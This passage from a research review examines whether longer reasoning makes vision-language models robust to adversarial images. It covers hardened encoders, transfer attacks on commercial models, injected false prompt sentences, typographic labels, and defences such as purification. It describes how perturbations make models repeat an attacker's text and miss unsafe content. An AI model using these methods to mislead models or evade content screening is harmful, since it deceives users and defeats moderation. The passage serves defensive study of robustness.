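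The significance threshold was p < 0.01, and only the two hardened models, FARE (p = 0.0046) and Delta2 (p = 0.0045), improved significantly on attacked images. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the gains of LLaVA-1.5 and of Qwen (p = 0.013) would also be significant, and only Llama's gain of a single image (p = 0.79) would not be.

A strict threshold is reasonable when a study makes ten such comparisons, because some will look significant by chance. But the same threshold excludes Llama's gain on clean images (p = 0.019), which conflicts with the paper's claim that all the models benefit from CoT on clean data.

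A statistically significant gain in one model and a non-significant gain in another don't show that the gains differ. On attacked images, FARE gained 9.5 points and LLaVA-1.5 gained 6.5, a difference of three points, or six photographs. Based on the counts implied by the p-values, each gain has a standard error of a little over three points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Chance could easily produce that difference, or the 4.5-point difference between the gains of LLaVA-1.5 and Delta2.

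The pattern across all five models is somewhat stronger evidence. The gain shrank under attack in each of the three unhardened models, by 5.3 points on average. That is about 2.5 standard errors if the results are independent, which they aren't fully, because the models were all tested on the same photographs. In the hardened models, the gain grew by 0.25 points on average. The two groups differ by 5.6 points, or about 1.4 standard errors.

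The data therefore suggest that an attack reduces the benefit of reasoning in ordinary models, but they don't show that hardening prevents this. Testing on a few thousand photographs would give a much clearer answer. The direct effect of hardening on accuracy under attack (18 points for FARE and 24 for Delta2) is too large to be due to chance.

### Longer reasoning in InternVL 3.5

Because none of the five models above is a reasoning model, McDonald and colleagues also tested a 20-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3.5. Its developers built it around OpenAI's open language model gpt-oss and used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. McDonald and colleagues hardened its vision encoder with FARE and used budget forcing to set the length of its reasoning.

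This hardening was light. Training ran for up to 16,000 iterations of 12 images each, or 192,000 images in total, and PGD took only two steps per image, with ε = 4/255. Training also included a loss on clean images to keep the model from getting worse on them.

In the main test, the prompt listed only the classes that occur in Attack-Bard. McDonald and colleagues report that scaling the reasoning to thousands of tokens significantly improved adversarial accuracy only when they had hardened the encoder first. Their example is an attacked photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. In 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the hardened model mentioned the snout 28 times and classified the weevil correctly. The original model mentioned it four times, said it was absent, and answered incorrectly.

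The example shows how a corrupted image can mislead a model's reasoning, but the number of times the model mentions a feature is weak evidence that reasoning helped. A model that mentions the same feature 28 times may be repeating itself because budget forcing prevents it from stopping. If it detected the snout from the beginning, it might have answered correctly with much less reasoning.

In a further test, where the prompt listed all 1,000 ImageNet classes, adversarial accuracy was only about 8% to 15%, even with reasoning budgets of up to 64,000 tokens. The original model improved as its budget grew to about 8,000 tokens, then mostly levelled off. The hardened models improved less evenly, and McDonald and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have damaged the models' general abilities.

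The RICH hypothesis predicts larger and more reliable gains in the hardened models. The 1,000-class test does not clearly show them, and it shows that an unhardened reasoning model can benefit from longer reasoning on attacked images. The error bars, which come from at least ten runs per setting, capture the randomness of the model's output but not how much the results would change with different photographs.

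The two tests list different classes, so their results don't directly contradict each other. With the shorter list, a model with a partly corrupted view of a weevil may only need to distinguish it from a few other insects, while the full list contains many more beetles. Still, the finding that reasoning helps only after hardening depends on the shorter list.

### Repeating a defensive instruction

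The white-box experiments increased inference-time compute by lengthening the prompt. The models answered in one word, without writing any reasoning. The experiments therefore test whether extra prompt text can outweigh an attacked image, not whether a model can reason its way to the right answer.

The model had to name the colour, shape or texture of an object. In one example, it had to name the colour of a soccer ball, and the accompanying text described a red soccer ball sitting in the grass. The model was instructed to defer to the text if it conflicted with the image. The attacker used PGD to make the model answer "gold". McDonald and colleagues repeated the statement about the red ball up to five times and recorded how many PGD steps the attacker needed.

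The table gives the average number of steps over four images and three attributes. A higher number means the attack took longer to succeed.

| Model | ε | No instruction | Statement once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
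| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

At ε = 64/255, the full instruction adds 37.8 attack steps for Delta2, 2.5 for FARE and 1.2 for LLaVA-1.5. This is the clearest rich-get-richer pattern in the study. At 16/255, the attack on Delta2 never succeeded within the limit of 100 steps.

FARE also fits the prediction about smaller perturbations, since the instruction adds 8.4 steps at 16/255 and 2.5 at 64/255. LLaVA-1.5 does not, gaining just over one step at either budget. In a variant of the test that included a budget of 8/255, the instruction raised LLaVA-1.5's average from 6.0 to 10.0 steps, so an even smaller perturbation may help it a little.

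Most of Delta2's improvement comes from the first copy of the instruction, which adds 25.4 steps. Four more copies together add 12.4. The averages after one and five copies have standard errors of 9.8 and 8.4, so the benefit of repeating the instruction is much less certain than the benefit of including it.

The instruction also contains the correct answer, so a model can reply "red" by copying the text without using the image of the ball. Delta2 may resist attacks longer because its hardened encoder limits how much the image can shift its answer from the one in the text. This defence would only help users who already know what the image shows, which people who need a classifier usually don't.

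To check whether any additional text would have the same effect, McDonald and colleagues replaced the instruction with random tokens. For Delta2 at 64/255, the number of steps rose from 15.5 without random tokens to 37.5 with two blocks, then fell to 18.0 with three and rose to 27.5 with five. They conclude that the text's content matters, because relevant text had a larger and steadier effect. This is probably right, but the random-token test used only the shape of one red ball and two runs. Its results also suggest that any extra text can slow the attack on Delta2 somewhat.

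The number of steps is an imperfect measure of robustness. An attack that takes 63 steps instead of 25 needs more computation but still succeeds. At 64/255, the attacker may also change what the picture shows. When the target answer was "cube", successful attacks on Delta2 made the ball look cuboid, and adding the defensive instruction made the cuboid shape more convincing. Attacks on LLaVA-1.5 added what looked like noise and left the ball round. If a person would also see a cube in the altered image, Delta2's answer is a reasonable description of it.

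The failed attacks on Delta2 at 16/255 may also overstate its robustness, because PGD used a step size of 0.1. If this refers to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a single step is larger than the whole perturbation budget of about 0.063. The attack could then only jump between the extremes of the allowed range and might have missed more effective perturbations in between.

Wu and colleagues found that long chains of reasoning can leak unwanted content. Lengthening the prompt by repeating an instruction avoids this risk because it adds no such chain. McDonald and colleagues make this point in response to concerns about scaling inference-time compute, but it doesn't apply to their CoT and InternVL experiments, where the model writes out its reasoning.

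### Starting the answer for the model

Another white-box experiment tested whether a model resists an attack better when its response begins correctly. The picture showed baseball players and contained the text "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore." PGD altered the image further, within 16/255, to make the model repeat this text. McDonald and colleagues began the model's response with an accurate description of the players, so the model could do what the user asked by stopping there.

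The attacker's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target text, so a higher loss means the model is less likely to produce that text. After 300 steps, telling the model to ignore text in the image raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for Delta2, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for FARE. LLaVA-1.5 repeated the attacker's text with the instruction but not without it. This difference may well be noise, since the experiment used one image and two runs, and LLaVA-1.5's loss without the instruction varied widely between the runs.

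For Delta2, the combination of instruction and description mattered. The instruction had little effect when the response had no prepared beginning, and it raised the loss only from 11.3 to 12.3 when the response began with random tokens. McDonald and colleagues suggest that an accurate description makes stopping the natural way to satisfy the instruction, which lowers the probability of the attacker's text.

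The result does not establish that reasoning protects hardened models. The prepared description resembles the start of a successful chain of reasoning, but the experimenters supplied it, basing it on the clean image. A model that reasons for itself has to describe the attacked image, and may get it wrong. The attack on Delta2 had also failed without the instruction, so the higher loss indicates a wider safety margin, but the outcome was the same.

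### Reasoning from another model's description

McDonald and colleagues also used separate models to describe images and to reason about them. Each of the three LLaVA models described the Attack-Bard photographs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then read each description, without seeing the photograph, and chose from a list of about 160 classes. It did this once with little reasoning and once with a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens.

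More reasoning did not improve Claude's accuracy on attacked images when the descriptions came from LLaVA-1.5. One photograph showed an American coot, a dark water bird. The descriptions in the table are shortened.

| Model that described the image | Description | Claude, little reasoning | Claude, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | An abstract picture of a person swimming | Seashore | Seashore |
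| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | A black duck in water | Drake | Drake |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | A black bird, possibly a duck, swimming | Redshank | American coot |

LLaVA-1.5's description doesn't mention a bird, so Claude has no reason to choose a coot. FARE's description is close but names the wrong kind of bird. Delta2's description doesn't specify the species, and Claude chooses the right class when it reasons more. This single success may be partly luck, because the experiment used random sampling and Claude might answer differently on another attempt.

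The experiment shows that reasoning can't restore information missing from a description, but the design almost guarantees this result because Claude can't look at the image again. A VLM can reason about its own visual tokens, so even if it first describes the coot as a swimmer, those tokens may still contain traces of a beak that it could notice later. The result therefore makes it plausible that corrupted visual information caused o1's plateau, but it doesn't show how much useful information o1's tokens still contained.

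McDonald and colleagues also report that Claude, using a hardened model's descriptions and little reasoning, did better than o1-v at its highest level of compute. This suggests that hardening helps more than longer reasoning, although the two systems received different prompts and may have chosen from different numbers of classes.

### The cost on clean images

Hardened models are less accurate on clean images. With CoT, LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.0%, FARE 71.0% and Delta2 72.5%, so the hardened models trailed by 11.0 and 9.5 points. With direct answering, they trailed by 8.0 and 7.5 points.

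Whether this cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that a share q of all images carries the Attack-Bard kind of perturbation. With CoT, the expected accuracy in per cent is

LLaVA-1.5: 82.0 − 37.5q

Delta2: 72.5 + 0.5q

The two are equal at q = 0.25, so Delta2 is better only if more than a quarter of the images are attacked. For FARE, the break-even point is 34%. Few ordinary services would see attacks that often. Stronger attacks would probably lower both break-even points, because white-box attacks reduced LLaVA-1.5's benchmark scores almost to zero while Delta2 kept much of its performance.

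Average accuracy is also the wrong measure when one successful attack can do serious harm. An operator screening uploads for banned images might accept more errors on harmless photographs to make evasion difficult. McDonald and colleagues therefore don't recommend adversarial training for every model, but suggest it may be most useful in security applications.

Reasoning can recover some of the clean accuracy lost by hardening the encoder. Delta2 with CoT scored 72.5% on clean images, slightly above the 69.5% that LLaVA-1.5 reached with direct answering, and 73.0% on attacked images, where LLaVA-1.5 reached 38.0%. Someone using LLaVA-1.5 without reasoning could therefore switch to Delta2 with reasoning without losing accuracy on clean images, but the model would generate much more text per image.

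## Commercial models against perturbations made on other models

Hardening a vision encoder requires access to it, so outsiders have to test GPT-6 and Claude as they are, usually with transfer attacks. Zhao, Li and colleagues introduced one such attack, M-Attack-V2, in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* in February 2026 and have since run it on newer models. It succeeded on 98% of images against OpenAI's reasoning model o3, 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 60% against GPT-6 Astra. When they raised GPT-5's reasoning effort, the success rate hardly changed.

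In this targeted attack, each test pairs a photograph with an unrelated target picture. The attacker alters the photograph, here by at most 16/255, to make a model describe it as if it showed the target. In one example from *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), many models described an altered photograph of a butterfly as a person in bed with cats.

Such perturbations transfer because encoders trained separately on large collections of pictures represent them in similar ways. Nie and colleagues found this similarity between CLIP encoders and the encoders of two open VLMs. A change that moves one encoder's representation of a photograph towards "street scene" therefore tends to have the same effect in other encoders.

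### From o1 to o3

The first version of M-Attack dates from March 2025, two months after OpenAI's tests of o1-v on Attack-Bard. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested it on three reasoning models and a related non-reasoning model for each. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 images and how often the model's description contained every keyword (such as "kid", "eating" and "cake") that the researchers had assigned to the target picture.

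| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Attack success (%) | All keywords (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 94 | 13 → 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Claude 3.7 thinking | 37 → 35 | 3 → 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78 → 81 | 11 → 17 |

The success rates within each pair differ by at most three images, which chance could easily explain. The reasoning models repeated all the keywords slightly more often, perhaps because they wrote longer descriptions.

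Attack-Bard had fooled o1-v on only 39% to 46% of images, even though any wrong label counted as a success. Much of the difference probably comes from the strength of the attack. When Li and colleagues used the method behind Attack-Bard with their own target pictures, it succeeded against GPT-4o on 9% of images, compared with 95% for M-Attack at the same budget.

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning made no difference because it happens only in text, and the paired models have similar vision components. OpenAI's o3 is a useful test of this explanation because it can zoom in on part of an image while it reasons, which produces new visual tokens. M-Attack-V2 still succeeded against o3 on 98% of images.

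That figure does not measure the effect of o3's reasoning, because Zhao and colleagues did not test a version of o3 that answers directly. The same attack succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o, the nearest comparison, but the two models differ in much more than reasoning.

### Noticing an anomaly without rejecting it

The o3 transcripts show that a model can notice something odd in an image and still give the answer the attacker wanted. Zhao and colleagues sort the responses into three types: no reasoning, simple reasoning, and reasoning that zooms in. In one response, o3 described something in the image as "glitchy". In the zoom-in example, it marked the centre of the picture as uncertain and inspected it more closely, but its final description was still close to the target picture.

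Zooming in may fail because the enlarged region contains the same altered pixels. The attack is also designed to make parts of the photograph resemble the target, so cropping may not weaken it as it weakened the attacks on CLIP.

These are selected examples, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often o3 noticed an artefact or whether noticing one made a correct answer more likely. The task was also to describe the picture, so a model that suspects tampering still has to write a description, and the most recognisable content may be what the attacker added. Asking o3 whether somebody had altered the image, and what it showed before, would more directly test whether it can reject the false content.

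Models without extended reasoning also respond to such artefacts. Li and colleagues examined older attacks that had failed and found vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract" in 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's responses, 11% to 29% of Claude 3.5's and 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's, depending on the attack. So a remark about a strange texture isn't evidence that the model detected the attack by reasoning.

People find these perturbations hard to spot too. In a small study by Zhao and colleagues, participants who knew that some images were perturbed identified 42% of those altered by M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they identified 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%.

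### Current models

The table gives M-Attack-V2's success rates on current models. The standard attack uses four CLIP encoders as surrogates, and the stronger one adds two models of other kinds. The last two columns give results for the standard surrogates at smaller budgets.

| Model | Standard, 100 pairs (%) | Stronger, 100 pairs (%) | Standard, 1,000 pairs (%) | 8/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
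| GPT-6 Astra | 60 | 73 | 53 | 44 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 75 | 52 | 51 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76 | 83 | 61 | 49 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 99 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 99 | 88 | 69 | 20 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 98 | 57 |

The GPT-6 models resist the attack better than the others, but adding two surrogates raised the success rate on Astra by 13 points. The 60% success rate on Astra is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve at this budget, and some of the model's apparent robustness may only reflect a poor match with the surrogates.

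The figures for 100 pairs are also imprecise. At a rate of 60%, the margin of error from sampling alone is about ten percentage points in either direction. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhao and colleagues report 68% and 69% for Astra, and 58% and 72% for Luna, under what appear to be the same or nearly the same settings.

The fall from o3's 98% to Astra's 60% may not reflect progress in reasoning. The two models may also differ in their encoders, training data, image resizing and any adversarial training, and OpenAI has not published enough to separate these causes. The scoring may differ too, since GPT-6.1 Sol judged the newer models and GPT-4o judged most of the older ones. The paper does not make clear which of them judged o3.

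Reasoning effort probably does not explain the improvement in GPT-6. Both GPT-5 and Astra ran at the "low" setting in the main comparison, and the attack succeeded on 100% of images against GPT-5 and 60% against Astra. The two models may do different amounts of reasoning at that setting, but the 40-point gap is far larger than any change from raising the setting in GPT-5.

### GPT-5 at three levels of effort

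Zhao and colleagues ran four attacks on GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. SSA-CWA is the older method behind Attack-Bard, and FOA-Attack is another recent transfer attack. Each cell gives the results at low, medium and high effort, in that order, as percentages of images.

| Attack | Attack success | At least one keyword | At least half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
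| SSA-CWA | 8 / 6 / 7 | 8 / 9 / 10 | 4 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| FOA-Attack | 94 / 96 / 96 | 90 / 90 / 87 | 67 / 69 / 68 | 23 / 21 / 24 |
| M-Attack | 98 / 96 / 93 | 89 / 85 / 80 | 65 / 61 / 60 | 25 / 16 / 20 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 100 / 96 / 99 | 92 / 90 / 88 | 79 / 73 / 71 | 30 / 25 / 27 |

Between low and high effort, the success rate fell by five points for M-Attack and by one each for M-Attack-V2 and SSA-CWA, and rose by two for FOA-Attack. Even M-Attack's fall is weak evidence that higher effort helps. If five images changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, the coin-toss test from the previous section would give p = 0.06. Any changes the other way would make the evidence weaker.

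The keyword results are slightly different. For the three strong attacks, the share of descriptions with at least one keyword fell by an average of about five percentage points between low and high reasoning effort. Most of this came from M-Attack, where the share fell from 89% to 80%. The share did not fall for SSA-CWA, though it started at only 8%. More reasoning may have made GPT-5 a little less likely to repeat the attacker's content, or it may have changed how the model words its descriptions.

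Comparing GPT-5 at different effort levels is a better test than comparing o3 with Astra because it varies effort within one product. But it includes no condition without reasoning, so it can't show whether GPT-5 would do better or worse if it answered immediately. The strong attacks also succeeded so often at low effort that reasoning had to overcome very effective perturbations to make any visible difference. Testing GPT-6 Astra at several effort levels would be more informative, since the attacks' success rate against it could rise or fall noticeably, but Zhao and colleagues ran it only at low effort.

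### GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8

Nie and colleagues, a separate research group, tested a wider range of reasoning effort. They used their own transfer attack, O-Attack, on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning, from none to extra high. Attack success did not fall consistently on either model. On GPT-5.5, it rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% at high effort, and the average similarity between the model's description and the target rose from 0.601 to 0.649.

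Nie and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not a reliable defence and can even amplify the errors. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. If they used about 100 pairs per level, as the whole-number percentages suggest, chance could easily produce a six-point rise. They also show an image that GPT-5.5 described correctly without reasoning and incorrectly at high effort, but one example can't establish a trend, and other descriptions may have gone from incorrect to correct.

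Apart from OpenAI's test of o1-v, no developer seems to have published its own results on adversarial images at different levels of reasoning effort. The companies could run this test with white-box attacks, which would show whether reasoning helps against an attacker who has the model's own encoder.

### Attack success and classification error

In the M-Attack studies, the model under test describes both the attacked photograph and the target picture, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counts as a success, so these success rates are not classification error rates.

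This measure can be too harsh or too lenient on a model. Suppose an attacker tries to turn a goldfinch into a market scene. The answer "a small yellow bird above a crowded market" might pass the threshold, although the model has still recognised the bird. If the model answers "a siskin on a branch", the attack fails by this measure, although a classifier that labelled the goldfinch a siskin would have made an error.

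The measured success rate also depends on the threshold. Nie and colleagues required a score above 0.5 when they tested M-Attack-V2, and reported success rates of 46.5% on GPT-5.4 and 76.4% on Claude 4.6. These rates are lower than those in the M-Attack-V2 paper, but that paper tested different models, so the threshold alone can't account for the difference. The keyword results also vary with the threshold within a single experiment. On GPT-6 Astra, 69% of descriptions contained at least one target keyword, 50% contained at least half of them, and only 20% contained all of them. Some matches are coincidental, since an attack with a success rate of at most 2% still produced a keyword in 13% to 14% of Astra's descriptions.

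Two other tests by Nie and colleagues come closer to measuring classification. In the first, six commercial models answered questions about photographs. Their average accuracy was 60.7% on clean images, 24.1% under M-Attack-V2 and 16.1% under O-Attack. The perturbations were computed without using the questions, but they harmed question answering as well as free descriptions.

In the second test, the models had to say whether an image contained a particular kind of unsafe content. O-Attack lowered GPT-5.5's detection rate for unsafe images from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models supported their wrong answers with descriptions of harmless scenes, such as people walking near a wall. As with the panda in *Stop Reasoning!*, the explanations were coherent and gave no sign of tampering. The two tests show how far the perturbations can mislead current models, but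 not whether reasoning makes this better or worse, because neither varied reasoning effort.

### Cleaning the image before the model sees it

An operator can also use inference-time compute on the image itself. Zhao and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. The table compares how DiffPure and ordinary JPEG compression perform against M-Attack-V2.

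| Model | No defence (%) | JPEG (%) | Light purification (%) | Strong purification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 97 | 72 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 67 | 68 | 20 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97 | 82 | 56 | 8 |

In GPT-5, strong purification lowered attack success far more than extra reasoning did, which fits the idea that the problem lies in the visual evidence. But purification this strong comes close to generating a new image, and it may remove the details that distinguish a goldfinch from a siskin. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well the models described clean images after purification, and they did not adapt the attack to the defence.

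## One model with reasoning off and on: altered pixels against written words

Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning, but only on altered photographs. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) compared attacks on the image with an attack on the text prompt, using Qwen3.5-9B, an open VLM whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Reasoning barely changed the success rates of three image attacks, but it raised the success rate of false statements in the prompt from 54.6% to 66.8%.

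An attacker can also write false words in the picture, which takes much less skill than computing a perturbation. The evidence on whether reasoning helps against this attack is older and less direct.

### Switching reasoning on in Qwen3.5

The benchmark contains 832 multiple-choice questions about physical scenes, such as which way a robot's gripper will move or whether a robot has finished its task. For each question, an AI agent chose a plausible wrong option as the attacker's target, and an image generator drew a scene in which that option would be correct. For the reasoning test, Lou and colleagues took 400 questions from across the benchmark's seven domains and kept the prompts and images the same at every reasoning level. They used four attacks:

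- FOA-Attack computes a perturbation on several CLIP encoders, within 16/255, that moves the photograph towards the target picture.
- Chain-of-Attack works in a similar way but also captions the altered image at each step and uses the caption to steer the next change.
- PhysPatch restricts the perturbation to part of the image, as a printed patch would.
- PromptInject leaves the image alone and adds a sentence to the user's prompt. The sentence either tells the model to identify the target as the main object or claims that a "perception system" has detected it.

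An attack counts as successful if the model answers incorrectly, even on questions it would have got wrong without the attack. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Reasoning off | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Attack (image) | 53.1 | 54.0 | 53.4 |
| FOA-Attack (image) | 47.2 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| PhysPatch (part of the image) | 25.4 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| PromptInject (text prompt) | 54.6 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
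| Average output in tokens | 76 | 1,958 | 2,080 |

The rates for the image attacks differ by at most 1.1 points, or about four questions. PromptInject's rate rises by 12.2 points, or about 49 questions. This is more than three standard errors, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The test's three levels cover a narrow range of reasoning. Output grew by only 6% between medium and high, so the results provide little evidence about larger reasoning budgets. With reasoning off, the model still wrote 76 tokens on average, because the prompt asked for two or three sentences of explanation before the answer. The experiment therefore compares a short chain of thought with a long one and has no condition in which the model answers directly.

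### How much damage the attacks did

The results of the reasoning test don't include the model's error rate without an attack. Lou and colleagues found an error rate of 31.4% in a separate check on 400 questions with compressed images. If that rate applied here at every level of reasoning, Chain-of-Attack would add about 22 percentage points of error and FOA-Attack about 16. PromptInject would add 23 points with reasoning off and 35 with it on.

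PhysPatch did almost no damage in the separate check, with an error rate of 30.1%, so its row in the table should be close to the result for unaltered images. That row stays at 25.4%, which suggests that longer reasoning did not change the model's general accuracy on these questions. If so, reasoning did not improve robustness to the image attacks in either sense from the opening section.

With reasoning disabled, PromptInject succeeded on this model 63.7% of the time across all 832 questions, 9 points more than in the reasoning test. A random sample of 400 would rarely differ that much, so some other detail probably changed, perhaps the wording of the injected sentence. The comparison within the reasoning test is still useful because the prompts stayed fixed, but the size of the effect may depend on such details.

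### Why reasoning might help an injected sentence

OpenAI's o1 ignored many injected instructions when it reasoned for longer, but in those tests the prompt usually told it which text to ignore. In PromptInject, the false sentence is part of the user's request and nothing marks it as untrustworthy, so the attack can work better on a model that follows the prompt more carefully.

The injected sentence also states a specific wrong answer in words that a chain of reasoning can repeat and build on. A pixel perturbation often causes an error without leading the model to the attacker's target. In the separate check, PromptInject and Chain-of-Attack each raised the error rate by about 24 points, but PromptInject raised the rate at which the model chose the attacker's target by 29.4 points, compared with 15.9 for Chain-of-Attack.

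Lou and colleagues also tested agents that can inspect the image while they reason. One agent had a tool for zooming and rotating. Depending on the underlying model, the tool's effect on the average success rate of image attacks ranged from a 5.7-point decrease to a 5.0-point increase, but with only 100 questions, differences of that size may be chance. A second agent, Visual Sketchpad, writes code to crop and analyse the image. Some attacks succeeded up to 8 points more often against it than against the model alone. Lou and colleagues attribute this to zooming that brought the attacker's content back into view, which may also have happened with o3.

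### Words inside the picture

The benchmark includes FigStep, an attack that places a second image containing the false statement beside the original. With reasoning off, FigStep succeeded on Qwen3.5-9B 47.0% of the time, and PromptInject succeeded 63.7% of the time on the same questions. Lou and colleagues did not repeat FigStep with reasoning on, so they measured the rise only for text in the prompt.

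A typographic attack places misleading words in the photograph itself. The attacker can hold up a handwritten label or add a word with image-editing software, and needs no gradients or perturbation budget. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, credits Goh and colleagues with showing in 2021 that a misleading label could make CLIP classify an image by the label instead of the object shown. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a later benchmark, SCAM, in which typographic attacks lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

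Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, printed 579 class names on ImageNet photographs that CLIP had classified correctly. Some words caused far more errors than others, and a word generally worked better when its CLIP vector was already close to the photograph's. For example, "siskin" would probably work better than "bus" on a picture of a goldfinch. They also found that CLIP sometimes chose a wrong class other than the printed one.

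Blocking every image that contains text is rarely practical. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that half the images in LAION-2B, a collection used to train open versions of CLIP, contain text. Many of those words presumably describe the picture correctly, so learning to read them would help an encoder.

### Finding the parts of the encoder that read

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, looked for the parts of CLIP's encoder that carry printed words. They examined attention heads, small units that each gather information from the squares of the image. For a given feature, a head's output is a weighted average F = Σⱼ Aⱼ · Vⱼ, where Aⱼ is the attention it pays to square j and Vⱼ is how strongly that square carries the feature. The effect on F of slightly raising the attention score for square j is

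∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ · (Vⱼ − F)

This value is large and positive when the head already attends to the square and the square carries the feature more strongly than average. Liu and colleagues printed words at known positions on 1,280 photographs and measured how much of this positive effect came from the squares containing the word. They used many random directions as candidate features, which avoided training a separate model to find meaningful ones.

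The search covered the last fifth of the encoder's layers and selected the heads that responded unusually strongly to text, 15 of them in one large CLIP model. Liu and colleagues then stopped these heads from passing information from the image squares to the vector that CLIP uses for classification. On ImageNet photographs with added words, that model's accuracy rose from 56.6% to 79.1%, and the share of images it classified as the printed word fell from 36.9% to 9.5%. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

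The same approach did little for current VLMs. When Liu and colleagues switched off the text-reading heads they found in seven versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, accuracy on questions about attacked images rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. They call these gains substantial, but they are small. The method may have found the wrong heads, since these VLMs lack the summary vector that guided the search in CLIP. Alternatively, the words may reach the language model by many routes, in which case a defence has to influence how the language model uses them, which reasoning could in principle do.

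### Prompts that ask the model to look more carefully

An older experiment suggests that words printed on an image mislead models less when the models write more before answering. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, added wrong answers to pictures in four tasks, including object recognition and counting, and tested two early open VLMs, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. When the prompt told the model to give the letter of an option directly, the added text reduced accuracy by an average of 42.07%. The average loss fell to 13.90% with prompts that supplied more information and asked for more description of the image.

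That is a much larger improvement than reasoning has produced against most image perturbations, but the prompts also changed things other than the amount of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also found that CLIP, which can't reason in words, almost completely resisted the attack when its options included descriptions such as a dog with the word "cat" written on it. Mentioning that the picture might contain a written word may therefore explain part of the VLMs' improvement.

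*Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that chain-of-thought prompts and instructions to ignore text in the image only partly protect models against attacks that use written words. It also describes text size as the strongest influence on whether an attack succeeds.

Instructions also help little when the model cannot separate the relevant content. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) used 300 images in which sharp outlines spell one phrase and soft shading spells another. People read the shaded phrase correctly in 96.3% of the full-size images. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, were correct at most 1% of the time, even when the prompt explained the two layers and told them step by step to ignore the outlines. With this prompt, several models reported a second phrase, but they usually invented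 it.

Shrinking the images from 512 to 64 pixels across removed the outlines, and the models then read the shaded phrase 93.7% to 100% of the time, whereas better instructions did not work. However, this was a reading test with no attack on classification, and the required output format left no room for written reasoning.

Turning on a model's reasoning mode may not make it reason about text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested whether small Qwen models copy misspelt text faithfully. With thinking enabled, Qwen3-VL wrote no reasoning and Qwen3.5 produced empty reasoning sections, so the near-identical scores don't measure the value of reasoning. Reporting output lengths, as Lou and colleagues did, helps show whether a model reasoned.

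### Blur, noise and irrelevant additions

Ordinary damage such as blur, sensor noise and fog also makes images harder to recognise, though it isn't designed to fool a model. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with the models they came from under 20 kinds of image corruption. They also built Distract-Bench, a set of 506 questions, mostly on mathematics and university subjects, and added true but irrelevant content to each picture. Human reviewers checked that the additions didn't change the correct answers.

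The corruption columns in the table below show averages over six general benchmarks, which include questions about charts, documents and text in photographs. All figures are accuracies in per cent, except the points lost.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost | Clean, Distract-Bench | With distractor | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.0 | 60.7 | 12.3 | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
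| R1-OneVision | 70.3 | 56.3 | 14.0 | 71.9 | 61.3 | 10.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 72.4 | 60.4 | 12.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 9.7 |
| MMR1 | 70.2 | 57.4 | 12.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 |
| Vision-R1 | 73.7 | 60.8 | 12.9 | 77.1 | 66.0 | 11.1 |
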